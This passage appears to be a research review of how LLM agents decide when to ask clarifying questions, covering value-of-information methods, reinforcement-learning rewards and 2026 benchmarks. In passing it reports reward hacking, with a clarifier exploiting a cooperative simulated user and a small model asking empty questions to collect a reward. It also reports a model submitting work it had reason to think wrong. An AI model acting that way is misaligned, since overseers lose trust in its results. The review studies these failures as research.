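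Two examples from the paper show the agent responding to the stakes. In an animal game with a cost of 0.05, it stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed "alpaca" at 55% confidence. A 90% confidence threshold would have kept it asking until the seventeenth question. In a medical case, an agent using the 90% threshold stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent continued to the thirteenth and got it right. On average, the effect of cost differed between models. When the cost rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini's questions per animal game fell from 8.5 to 4.2, but GPT-4.1's fell only from 11.8 to 11.5.

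### Open questions, and users who can correct mistakes

The method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, called REVOIR, doesn't need a fixed list of intentions or answers. In their question-answering experiments, it works as follows:

1. The language model lists up to five readings of the request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The program turns the scores into weights that sum to one.
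2. The model proposes five questions in ordinary language.
3. For each question and each reading, the model plays a user who has that reading in mind and writes a reply. With five of each, this produces 25 replies.
4. After each reply, the model reweights the readings, drafts a final answer and grades the draft against them. The average grade, minus the cost of the messages, is the value of asking.
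5. The model also drafts an answer from what it knows now and grades it in the same way. If the user will be able to correct the answer, the program adds the expected benefit of a second attempt.
6. The agent asks the best question if that has the higher value. Otherwise, it gives its answer.

The penalty for a message's length is zero up to a threshold, for example 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user, and rises to 1 at twice the threshold. If a question and its answer are both short, the agent therefore asks the question whenever it expects any improvement at all.

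Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built a version of REVOIR that differs only in that it aims to reduce entropy instead of improving the answer. Both versions answered ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in a film that has several remakes. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR's best score for correctness was 0.553, with an average of 5.6 questions. The entropy version peaked at 0.540 with 5.3 questions, and at larger word budgets it asked up to nine without improving. These differences are small, but the available range is also small, since the same model scored 0.495 with no questions and 0.619 when shown the right answer and told to put it in its own words.

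The results were much clearer on ADAPT, a simulated household in which an agent prepares meals for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 59% of the preferences of users whose profiles were among its examples and 56% for new users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions on this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without example profiles, REVOIR satisfied 50–52%, about the same as an agent that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions. The examples evidently account for some, but not all, of its lead over the fine-tuned model. REVOIR had to ask all of its questions before it started work, while the other agents could ask as they went along, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues regard as a handicap for REVOIR.

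Most earlier work on clarification assumed that a conversation ends when the agent answers. But if the user can reply "no, I meant the remake", an answer can also reveal what the user meant, as a question would. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, a right answer is worth 1, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1. Asking first is worth 0.9. Answering at once with the more likely meaning is worth 0.6 if the answer is final, so the agent should ask. If the user can correct a wrong answer, answering at once is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the agent should guess.

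The table shows how REVOIR's behaviour changed with Llama-3.1-8B when the simulated user could make corrections.

| Free words per message (agent / user) | Questions when the answer is final | Questions when the user can correct | Corrections | Questions and corrections together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| 200 / 100 | 3.95 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 3.07 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |

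The agent asked about half as many questions at every budget. The total number of times the user had to step in also fell, except at the smallest budget, where it rose slightly. The total rose for every other method tested on this model. Correctness was a little higher with corrections than without.

This strategy depends on wrong first attempts being harmless. In the example, asking becomes better than guessing once the penalty for a wrong guess exceeds 0.15. In the question-answering experiment, a rejected answer earned nothing but was not penalized, which is reasonable when the answer is a fact about a film but not when a wrong attempt deletes a branch.

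### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a model that can reason at length before it replies works out for itself when to ask a question. They ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, using a standard prompt called ReAct in which the model writes a thought and then either asks or answers. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its correctness improved little and unevenly. They found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They think the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to consider whether they have understood the question. All three are small models, so the result may not apply to the largest ones.

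Gemini also beat all the interactive methods when it could not ask questions and its reasoning was set above the minimum. Asked who played Santa, it listed the actors from the 1947 original, the 1994 remake and two television versions. The grading did not penalize length, so an answer that covered every reading did well. Users may often prefer such an answer to a factual question. An agent that has to act usually can't cover every reading in this way. For example, if a user wants one of two branches deleted, deleting both would not satisfy them.

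Claude Haiku 4.5 came closer to responding sensibly to corrections. It asked few questions in any setting, and with most methods it almost stopped asking when the user could correct it. So a model can, without explicitly calculating the tradeoff, behave as if it had weighed asking against being corrected, though Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suspect that this reflects habits from training.

### Questions about a tool's settings

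When an agent acts through software, the software limits what the user can have meant. For example, a tool for cancelling subscriptions has fields for the service and the type of cancellation, each of which accepts only certain values. Suri and colleagues treat the values of these fields as the hidden state. Their system, SAGE-Agent, considers every combination of values that fits the conversation. It treats a field the user has specified as certain, and assigns a probability of 1/n to each value of an unspecified field with n possible values. It then multiplies the probabilities across fields to get the probability of a complete tool call.

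Suppose a user with four subscriptions says "cancel my subscription", and the tool can either pause a subscription or end it permanently. There are eight possible calls, each with a probability of 1/8. Asking which service would raise the probability of the best call to 1/2, a gain of 0.375. Asking whether to pause or end it would raise the probability only to 1/4, a gain of 0.125. The agent therefore asks about the service first. When the user replies, it removes the values that the reply rules out and recalculates.

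The agent subtracts a penalty from a question's value that grows with each repeat question about the same field, with no penalty for the first. It stops asking when the value of the best remaining question is too low compared with the probability of the best call.

Suri and colleagues tested it on ClarifyBench, a set of 716 requests about documents, vehicles, stock trading, travel and files, with a language model playing the user. They report 7–39% higher coverage on ambiguous tasks than strong baselines, with 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions.

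The method treats all wrong calls as equally bad, because the reward is 1 for the intended call and 0 for any other. In the subscription example, it assigns the lower value to the question that would prevent an unwanted permanent cancellation. A designer could correct this by giving each kind of error its own loss, as in the branch example.

### Beliefs that may not be accurate

All the value-of-information methods depend on the agent's probabilities, and there is little evidence that these are accurate. Dong and colleagues compared their models' stated probabilities with how often the most likely candidate was correct, and found the models reasonably well calibrated on animals and less so on diseases. They say the method did well anyway, and they expect it to improve as models become better calibrated.

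In a POMDP, Bayes' rule ensures that the average belief after an answer equals the belief before it. Dong and colleagues have the model estimate its probabilities again after each imagined answer, and REVOIR's question-answering version rescores its readings in a similar way, so neither method guarantees this equality. Suppose the agent is 70% sure of branch A and estimates that it would be 90% sure of A after either a yes or a no. The program would calculate a gain of 0.2 from the question, although neither answer would change which branch the agent deletes. A model that becomes more confident whenever a conversation gets longer would therefore overestimate the value of useless questions.

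SAGE-Agent doesn't ask the model for probabilities. It counts the possible values of each field and treats them as equally likely. Suri and colleagues say this cleanly separates what the user has left open from what the model happens to predict, but equal probabilities are also an assumption. If nineteen out of twenty users who say "cancel" want to end a subscription, an agent that assumes an even split will ask many of them a needless question.

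KnowNo handles inaccurate confidence scores better than the other systems because it checks them against known answers. Labelling 400 multi-step examples for this took about four hours. The method should work for a robot that does similar jobs every day, but a general assistant has no obvious set of typical requests to calibrate on.

### The imagined user

REVOIR simulates user replies by prompting the model to play a "brilliant laconic user" who packs as much relevant information as possible into very few words. Real users are often less helpful, so these simulations probably make questions look more valuable and less burdensome than they are.

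Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested how much this matters by having the user in the experiment give replies such as "Just go with your best guess" 20% of the time, without telling the agent to expect them. When the agent's answer was final, REVOIR still had the highest correctness with both models they tried. When the user could make corrections, REVOIR came within 0.004 of the entropy version's correctness on the smaller model and asked about half as many questions. The pattern held as they raised the share of unhelpful replies to 90%, while the correctness of the ReAct agents fell visibly.

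An unhelpful reply of this kind is the easiest to handle because it barely changes the agent's belief. The experiment did not include a user who misreads the question and confidently gives a wrong answer, which would do more harm. The user was also a language model, though a different one from the agent's. When nine people reviewed the simulated user's decisions, they agreed with 64 of its 71 acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections, so real users might have made fewer corrections.

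### Looking one question ahead

Dong and colleagues' agent and REVOIR both use one-step lookahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave longer lookahead to future work.

One-step lookahead should have failed in the animal game. Without questions, GPT-4.1 guessed correctly 1% of the time, as expected with 100 candidates. After a yes-or-no answer, the agent can make one guess for "yes" and another for "no", so its chance of being right can at most double, to 2%. With a reward of 1 for a correct guess, the first question is therefore worth at most 0.01, or 0.02 if "maybe" is also a possible answer, as it was in the simulations for this game. Since each question carries a penalty of 0.05, an agent with accurate beliefs and one-step lookahead would give up immediately. Yet seven good yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any of 100 animals, for a total penalty of 0.35.

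In fact, GPT-4.1 asked more than eleven questions per game at that cost. Its early estimates must have been much too high. In the published alpaca game, the figure beside the first question is 0.26. The agent apparently asked because it overestimated the value of a single answer, which made up for its failure to look further ahead. If so, the better calibration that Dong and colleagues hope for could make the agent worse at this game unless it also learns to plan several questions at a time.

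The two errors do not always cancel. At a cost of 0.01 per question, the agent stopped after about twelve questions and identified 76% of the animals. Asking all twenty raised this to 87% for an extra cost of only 0.08. Stopping too early is less likely in the medical game, because with 15 diseases and a reward of 10, even the first answer can be worth up to about 0.67.

ADAPT is less demanding in this respect because each preference the agent learns can improve the meal without the others, so almost any relevant answer has some value by itself. REVOIR's good results on ADAPT are therefore weak evidence of how well it would do when several answers are useful only in combination, as in the branch example with a loss of 30.

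### The computing cost

Simulating replies takes a lot of computation. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR used 10,600 to 21,500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), depending on the word budget, which is four to eight times the 2,600 that ReAct used. REVOIR either roughly matched ReAct's correctness with half the questions or exceeded it by about 0.01 with more questions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that simpler ways of using extra computation don't use fewer tokens. Running ReAct 20 times at each step and choosing the best result by vote and a judge reached 0.564, slightly above REVOIR's best, but used 73,900 tokens. They treat the expense of computing as marginal compared with the user's time. That is plausible when the alternative is interrupting a professional, but the user also has to wait while the agent simulates 25 replies, and the cost function leaves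 out this wait because it counts only words.

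## How training affects exploring and asking

An agent that had learned when to ask would not need to simulate dozens of replies before each decision. Several groups have tried to teach language models when to ask. Their results depend on what the training rewards and whether the model ever asks a question during training.

### Exploring for next time

The word "exploration" covers two activities. An agent that will face the same choice many times can try an unfamiliar option to choose better in future. An agent can also gather information to clarify an ambiguous request, even if it never sees another like it.

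Researchers usually study exploring with a multi-armed bandit, a row of imaginary slot machines with unknown payout rates. Suppose an agent knows that one machine pays out 55% of the time, while a new machine's rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. With one pull left, the agent should use the familiar machine, because the new one pays out 50% of the time on average. With two pulls left, it should try the new one. If it wins, the new machine's expected rate rises to 67% and the agent should stay with it. If it loses, it should go back to the familiar machine. This strategy yields an average of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about 1.108 wins, compared with 1.10 from using the familiar machine twice. Exploring is worthwhile here only because the agent can use what it learns on a later pull, whereas asking which branch to delete can be worthwhile even if the agent will never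 delete another.

Both problems fit the POMDP framework, with the payout rates or the user's intention as the hidden state, but they require different skills. In a bandit, the agent has to keep track of noisy results over many trials and sometimes accept a lower reward now to learn more. To clarify a request, it has to notice that the request can be read two ways and ask a question to find out which one the user meant. A model could do badly at one and well at the other, so bandit results are only indirect evidence about asking clarifying questions.

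*Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) set up the bandit test for language models by putting the problem description and the results so far entirely in the prompt, without changing the model. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) examined three failures in this kind of task. Models settled too early on the best option they had seen, favoured actions that appeared often in the record, and failed to act on what they knew (the "knowing-doing gap"). Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models on the models' own written reasoning. In bandits and tic-tac-toe, the trained models explored more and the knowing-doing gap narrowed. Both papers predate current models, so they are better evidence that training can change exploration than of how much today's models explore.

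### Battleship with questions

A closer parallel to clarification is the version of Battleship in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025). One player, the Captain, has to sink ships hidden on an 8 × 8 grid. On each turn the Captain either fires at a square or asks the other player, the Spotter, a question. The Spotter sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no. Anything the Captain learns helps only with the current board.

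Grand and colleagues recorded 126 games between 42 people. Pairs who asked more questions tended to aim better, with a correlation of 0.68, though keener players may both ask more and aim better. Human Spotters answered correctly 92.5% of the time, so a question that divides the possibilities evenly yields about 0.62 bits instead of 1.

Language models varied widely as Captains. GPT-5 matched or exceeded the average person, while Llama-4-Scout, a weaker model, beat random firing in only 69% of games. About 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's could not yield any information, because the answer already followed from what the model had seen.

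Grand and colleagues then added an ordinary program that kept a set of possible boards, weighted by how well they fitted the answers so far. The language model proposed several questions, and the program chose the one with the highest expected information gain. This raised the average gain by up to 0.227 bits per question, to 94% of the maximum possible with a Spotter that sometimes makes mistakes. The model could evidently write good questions but not pick them out, which resembles the knowing-doing gap in the bandit experiments.

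The program also decided when to stop asking. It asked another question only if the best chance of a hit it expected to have after the answer, multiplied by a discount γ, was higher than its best chance now. Suppose a ship is equally likely to be in the top or bottom half, and the best square in each half has a 20% chance of a hit. A reliable answer about which half would raise the best chance to 40%, so the program would ask when γ is above one half. This is again one-step lookahead, and it ignores how many questions remain.

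Llama-4-Scout's win rate against people rose from 8% to 82% when the program chose its questions, its shots and when to switch between them. Its win rate against GPT-5 rose from 0% to 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's computing cost.

With ordinary requests, unlike in Battleship, the agent has to recognize that there is something to ask. The Captain knows from the rules that the board is hidden and that questions are available, but a user who writes "delete the old branch" gives no such warning.

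### Why raters might prefer a guess

Language models may guess instead of asking because of how people rate their replies. In a common form of training, raters see a conversation and rank several possible next replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that a rater who sees only the next reply cannot easily tell what a clarifying question would have led to, so a complete answer that presumes one meaning can look better than a question. They present this explanation of commercial models' behavior as speculation.

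Suppose five people ask who won the football championship, three meaning soccer and two meaning American football. A direct answer about soccer gives three of them what they wanted, while "Which kind of football?" gives none of them an answer yet, so the direct answer could easily win a vote between the two replies.

Zhang and colleagues instead score a question by the conversation that follows. For each intended meaning, a simulated user replies to the question and the model then answers. The question's score is the share of users who get the right answer. In the football example, the direct answer scores 0.6. The question scores 1 if the model then answers all five users correctly. If it still answers only three correctly because its knowledge of American football is poor, the question also scores 0.6, and Zhang and colleagues break the tie in favour of answering directly.

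They trained three small models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on questions from real Google searches. Training on the new scores improved F1 by 4–5% compared with training on ratings of a single reply. F1 here measures how well the answers matched what the different users wanted. The method also made the models about 3% more accurate at judging whether to ask a question.

The experiment supports part of the argument, since changing only how the preferences were assigned made the models' questions more useful. It does not show that human raters caused the problem in commercial models, because programs supplied all the preferences and the trained models were much smaller.

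This scoring can also produce too many questions, because an extra exchange counts against a question only in a tie. If four of the five people had meant soccer, the direct answer would score 0.8 and the question could still score 1, so training would favour asking all five people in order to help one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much of a burden it is for each person to reply, which the score leaves out.

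### When the reward counts only the final result

Agents increasingly learn from whether they complete a task rather than from human ratings of each reply. This might fix the problem, because a useful question makes success more likely. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) provide a test in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* They trained Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables in which about 16% of requests are ambiguous. One such request is for a company's operating loss carryforward, but it doesn't specify 2018 or 2019.

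Li and colleagues first trained a model to imitate about 1,300 sample conversations that included clarifying questions, but it asked none in the test. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for the accuracy of its final answer. This reward didn't penalize questions, yet the model asked them on only 8.7% of ambiguous requests.

The reason probably lies in how the model explores during training. Li and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model makes several attempts at the same request and becomes more likely to repeat those that score above the group's average. If it asks a question in 1% of its attempts, a group of five contains a question only about 5% of the time. The other groups provide no evidence about whether asking would have helped. The first question must also be good enough to improve the answer, or the model learns to avoid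 questions. Exploration across many attempts, as in a bandit problem, therefore affects whether the model learns to gather information within a single request.

Prompting did not solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues gave the untrained model a prompt that let it choose between asking and answering, it asked on 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones. Its accuracy score was 0.31 when it always answered directly, but fell to 0.18 when another prompt made it ask every time. This was a small model released in 2024, and a larger one might follow such instructions better.

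### Rewarding questions for what they reveal

One way to give the model a stronger signal is to reward each question separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains a small model, the clarifier, to work alongside an agent that carries out customer-service tasks. After each tool call, the clarifier decides whether to ask the user something. Its reward is

R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / L

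where G is a written statement of what the user wants, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, and Q and A are the question and answer. The clarifier itself supplies the probabilities. A positive reward means that the exchange made the true goal more probable, and not asking earns zero.

In one example, the user wants to exchange a pair of black sneakers for gray ones and pay any difference with a particular gift card. Asking the user to confirm the exchange, which repeats what the user has already said, earns the clarifier a reward of −0.05. Asking how the user wants to pay gets the gift card's number and earns 0.65, because each token of the goal becomes about 1.9 times as probable on average.

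In early training with this reward, the clarifier learned to keep asking vague questions, such as whether there was anything else to add. The simulated user was so cooperative that these questions were enough to make it reveal more of its hidden instructions. The remedy was a stricter simulated user that answers vague questions with replies like "No, that's all." and gives details only in response to specific questions.

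With the stricter user, training reduced questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. The agent, Qwen3-8B, completed 17.8% of tasks with the trained clarifier, 14.9% with the untrained one and 15.4% with none. These gains are tiny in absolute terms. On retail tasks, the agent completed only two more tasks out of 115 than it did with no clarifier. More convincingly, the same clarifier helped all five agents tested, on both retail and airline tasks, and raised their average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%.

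In the same paper, removing the second term of the reward, the probability before the question, reduced success to 12.8%. This result is harder to interpret because training compares questions asked at the same point in a conversation. The term is the same for all of them, so subtracting it should not change which question scores best. The two versions may have given different scores to the decision not to ask.

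Even with a strict user, a question earns credit for recovering any detail in the goal statement, whether or not the detail affects what the agent does. There is also no penalty for taking up the user's time.

Still, the trained clarifier may ask too little in this setting. In a test that varied the maximum number of questions, average success peaked at more than 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell. That test sampled the clarifier's output instead of always taking the most probable text, so the comparison with 17.8% is uncertain.

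The clarifier can also intervene too late, because it runs only after a tool call. In one case, a user wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", which could have meant the price of the upgrade or the total fare. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked which one the user meant.

### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

Li and colleagues' own method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the one for a correct final answer. The first, counterfactual information gain, measures how useful the user's reply was. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply in the conversation. If the reply "as of December 31, 2019" makes the correct figure of 73,260 much more probable, the model gets a large reward for its question. It gets little reward for eliciting irrelevant details, because the calculation uses the probability of the answer rather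 than that of a full statement of the user's goal.

The copy of the model used for scoring has to stay fixed because a model that keeps changing would also change how it scores its own questions. When Li and colleagues used the current version of the model for scoring, the model asked clarifying questions on only 23% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% for the full method.

The second reward depends on whether the model asks at all, and uses labels that mark which requests are ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets 0 for answering one directly.

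The table shows how each reward affects the 7B model. Accuracy is the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rewards besides the final answer | Accuracy | Accuracy after asking | Asked on ambiguous requests | Asked on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity reward only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
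| Both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ambiguity reward accounts for most of the increase in asking, but on its own it can lead a model to ask useless questions. A 3B model trained with it but without the information-gain reward asked about as often as one trained with both, yet its accuracy after asking was close to zero. A model gets the ambiguity reward for any question, regardless of content, and the small model apparently learned to get it without learning what to ask.

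Even a modest rate of unnecessary questions (last column) adds up, because clear requests are far more common than ambiguous ones. In 100 typical PACIFIC requests, the full method would ask a question on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. About six in ten of the requests that prompted a question would not have needed one.

The ambiguity reward itself may be part of the cause. If the model assigns a request probability p of being ambiguous, the average reward is 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) for asking and −0.3p for answering directly. Asking is better when p is above one third. If the model also received a reward of 0.3 for correctly answering a clear request directly, the threshold would be one half, so leaving out that reward encourages asking. This calculation is only a rough guide, because training rescales the rewards within each group of attempts.

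The amount of over-asking also depends on the underlying model. When Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B the same way, it asked on 81% of ambiguous requests but only 3% of clear ones, and it was slightly less accurate than the Qwen model. Training did not make the Qwen model ask indiscriminately either, since it asked much less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions it had not seen in training (6% and 9%).

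Both this method and the clarifier for customer-service agents depend on the simulated user. Li and colleagues checked eight conversations in which a 3B model played the user, and its replies matched the user's true intention in only one. When asked which period the request concerned, it answered fiscal year 2019, although the user had meant the change from the first quarter to the second. Such a reply makes a good question look useless, and the model trained with this simulator asked questions on only 46% of ambiguous requests. A 7B model gave suitable replies in all eight, and training with it worked almost as well as training with GPT-4o.

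### Comparing asking with carrying on

An agent may succeed after asking a question that made no difference, because it might have guessed correctly without asking or asked the same thing a moment later. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures a question's contribution by comparing two sets of runs that start from the same point in a conversation, with the same simulated user. In one set the agent continues as it normally would, and in the other it has to ask a particular question first. The value of the question is the difference between the average results.

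This value depends on what the agent does with the answer. In the branch example with a loss of 30, suppose an agent would normally leave both branches alone. If it asks once and deletes A on hearing "A", it can expect 0.63 − 0.03 × 30 = −0.27, so asking leaves it worse off. If it asks twice and deletes only when the answers agree, it can expect 0.51. Huang and colleagues measure the result of the whole task, so the value of the first question can include the benefit of a second, which one-step lookahead leaves out. The value includes that benefit only if the agent already tends to ask the second question.

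The value also changes as the agent learns. An agent that gets better at using answers gains more from asking, while one that gets better at guessing gains less. CLEAT therefore trains two components together. One is the agent, and the other is a small predictor, called the controller, which estimates the value of each possible question. At each selected point in a conversation, the system runs the task five times:

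1. It lets the agent carry on normally in two of the runs.
2. In two more, it starts with a question that the controller tends to rate highly.
3. In the last, it starts with a different question, chosen without the controller's ratings, in case the controller has underrated it.

The third step is exploration in the bandit sense, since it tries an option that looks worse to estimate its value more accurately next time. The system then uses the results to update both components. A single comparison is very noisy. If the agent succeeds half the time either way, the difference between two averages, each over two runs, has a standard error of 0.5, which is as large as almost any real benefit. The controller can learn only because it combines comparisons from many conversations.

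Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT with Qwen3-4B, a small model, in ten settings, and it had the highest average score in every one. It beat the next-best method by 63.7% to 50.5% on travel planning, but by less than two points in several other settings. On a benchmark that tests whether an agent asks about vague instructions and proceeds on complete ones, the trained model made the right decision 84% of the time, compared with 66% before training.

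The most useful comparison for choosing a reward changed only what guided the choice of questions to try during training. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Setting | Before training | No guidance | Guided by information gain | Guided by predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7 | 56.2 | 61.0 | 63.7 |
| Turtle (puzzle) | 18.0 | 26.1 | 28.5 | 29.8 |
| Airline service | 23.8 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 35.0 |
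| Retail service | 20.9 | 30.5 | 31.7 | 32.5 |
| Telecom service | 20.0 | 22.8 | 20.8 | 24.9 |
| Requests with false premises | 57.2 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 61.3 |

Guidance by information gain helped in four settings but hurt in airline and telecom service. In those two, questions and tool calls count against the same turn limit, and Huang and colleagues suggest that informative questions may have left too few turns for the task. This explanation is tentative because retail service has the same kind of limit but did not show the effect, and scores typically varied by two or three points between runs. The 12-point difference on airline service is too large to attribute to that variation.

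The agent keeps much of what it learns from CLEAT. After training, it scored 59.5% on travel planning without the controller's ratings, still well above the other methods. Before training, it copied a user's remark about wanting "the same airline logo on every plane" into a flight search, which failed. After training, it inferred that the user wanted to fly with one airline and chose a suitable itinerary. An information reward would give the agent the same credit for the user's reply in both cases.

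CLEAT could still ask too many questions. The controller asks its highest-rated question whenever the predicted benefit is above zero. Huang and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question if the benchmark specifies one, and otherwise set it to zero. Any predicted benefit, however small, then justifies interrupting the user, unless a limit on turns counts against asking. Picking the best of up to six candidate questions adds to the risk. If all six were worthless, and the controller's errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, at least one question would appear worth asking 98% of the time. In practice the errors are probably correlated, which makes this less likely. A designer could reduce the problem by setting a realistic penalty per question, which the method already allows.

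CLEAT would be harder to train on real conversations because it needs five versions of the same conversation from the same point, with a user who has the same goal in each version and remembers none of the others. Only simulated users meet these conditions, so the agent learns how much its questions help them.

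## What tests show about asking too little, too much or about the wrong thing

An agent's overall success rate does not show why it fails. Suppose the coding agent told to "delete the old branch" deletes the wrong one. It may not have noticed that two branches fit the description, or it may have noticed and picked one anyway. It may have asked a question unrelated to which branch to delete, or asked the right question and misused the answer. These failures need different fixes, and several benchmarks published in 2026 help tell them apart.

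How often an agent asks also depends on its instructions. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 tasks with some of the necessary information removed and a tool for asking a simulated user. It asked 186 questions across 300 attempts. It asked 266 when told that the user was in a live session waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Questions carried no penalty in any condition. The agent passed 65% of the tasks' checkpoints with the attentive user and 56% with the busy one, so the extra 142 questions helped somewhat.

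### Gaps that agents do not notice

In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice ambiguity during a long web search. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that each take several searches to answer. They rewrote the questions so that a description could fit several films or product versions, or contain a factual error. The questions contain 463 of these flaws, about 2.2 per question, and a simulated user has a clue that resolves each one.

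Each model worked once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that warned of possible ambiguity and encouraged questions. The table shows the results without and with the warning. The F1 score measures how well the model detected ambiguous steps.

| Model | F1 for detecting ambiguity | Times it asked, per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% → 76% | 0.81 → 1.40 | 41% → 53% |
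| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 62% → 74% | 0.84 → 1.40 | 43% → 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% → 69% | 0.58 → 1.05 | 40% → 39% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 16% → 52% | 0.07 → 0.42 | 12% → 15% |
| Average of ten models | 45% → 65% | 0.55 → 1.05 | 29% → 34% |

Qwen3.6-Max almost never asked without the warning. When it did, 95% of its questions were on target and 90% moved the search forward, the best figures of any model. It may have asked only in the most obvious cases, but it could evidently write good questions, and its main problem was failing to recognize when one was needed.

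The warning raised the average detection score by 20 points but the share of correct answers by only five points. An agent usually has to fill more than one gap to answer a DiscoBench question, and even with the warning the models asked roughly one question per task. Some models may also have made mistakes before they reached the later gaps.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) makes gaps harder to notice by placing many of them where an agent finds them only after starting work. It has 150 software tasks and 150 database queries, each with three to five gaps. For example, one query asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who supplies the missing detail if the question targets a specific gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The table gives the results for database queries.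 An agent passes if it succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

None of these four models passed more than 9% of the software tasks when it had to ask. GPT-5.5, a later model, passed 32% of the software tasks and 27% of the database queries, and asked about 53% of the gaps overall.

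An agent must close every gap to pass a HiL-Bench task, so one that notices a moderate share of the gaps can still have a low pass rate. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four in only 14% of attempts. Over three attempts, it has about a 36% chance of finding all four at least once, which is close to Claude's pass rate. The first answer is worth nothing by itself, as in the branch example with a loss of 30.

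Irrelevant questions did not affect whether an agent passed, but they lowered a separate score, Ask-F1, which combines the last two columns of the table. Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each other question. With these two values alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap, and a further reward for the share of gaps found lowers that threshold. The trained model asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it had probably learned something more general than where database requests tend to be vague.

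### Noticing a gap and guessing anyway

An agent may notice that information is missing and still not ask for it. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort the records of more than 3,600 failed attempts by type of failure. They conclude that the GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 often recognized that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 used a column called `economic_resilience` to represent "stable economic conditions", even though the supplied documentation stated that the column did not exist in the database.

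The evidence for this contrast between models is rather weak. When Claude could not ask questions, it submitted work it had reason to think was wrong in 45% of the database failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, but that is only 9 of 20 attempts. When it could ask, the figure was 8 of 20, or 40%, compared with 29% to 35% for the other three models. The low share of gaps that the GPT models asked about is better evidence that they missed things.

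Including an "I do not know" option in a test distinguishes more clearly between noticing that information is missing and asking for it. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 image-reading models on pictures that did not contain enough information to answer a question, such as a picture of an object hidden behind blocks. In the multiple-choice version, a model could name the object, answer "I do not know", or ask the user to help, for example by moving the blocks. If it asked, it received the next picture in a prepared series. A model that chose "I do not know" had apparently noticed that information was missing but did not try to get it.

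On the hidden-object test, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini made almost no requests and got nothing right. GPT-5.2 averaged 25% across all seven tests, but only 13% without the test on cropped photographs, where it scored 94%. Those photographs come from a well-known public collection, and De Min and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's models were trained on them. The models did far better when given the clear picture from the start, so poor image recognition does not explain the low scores.

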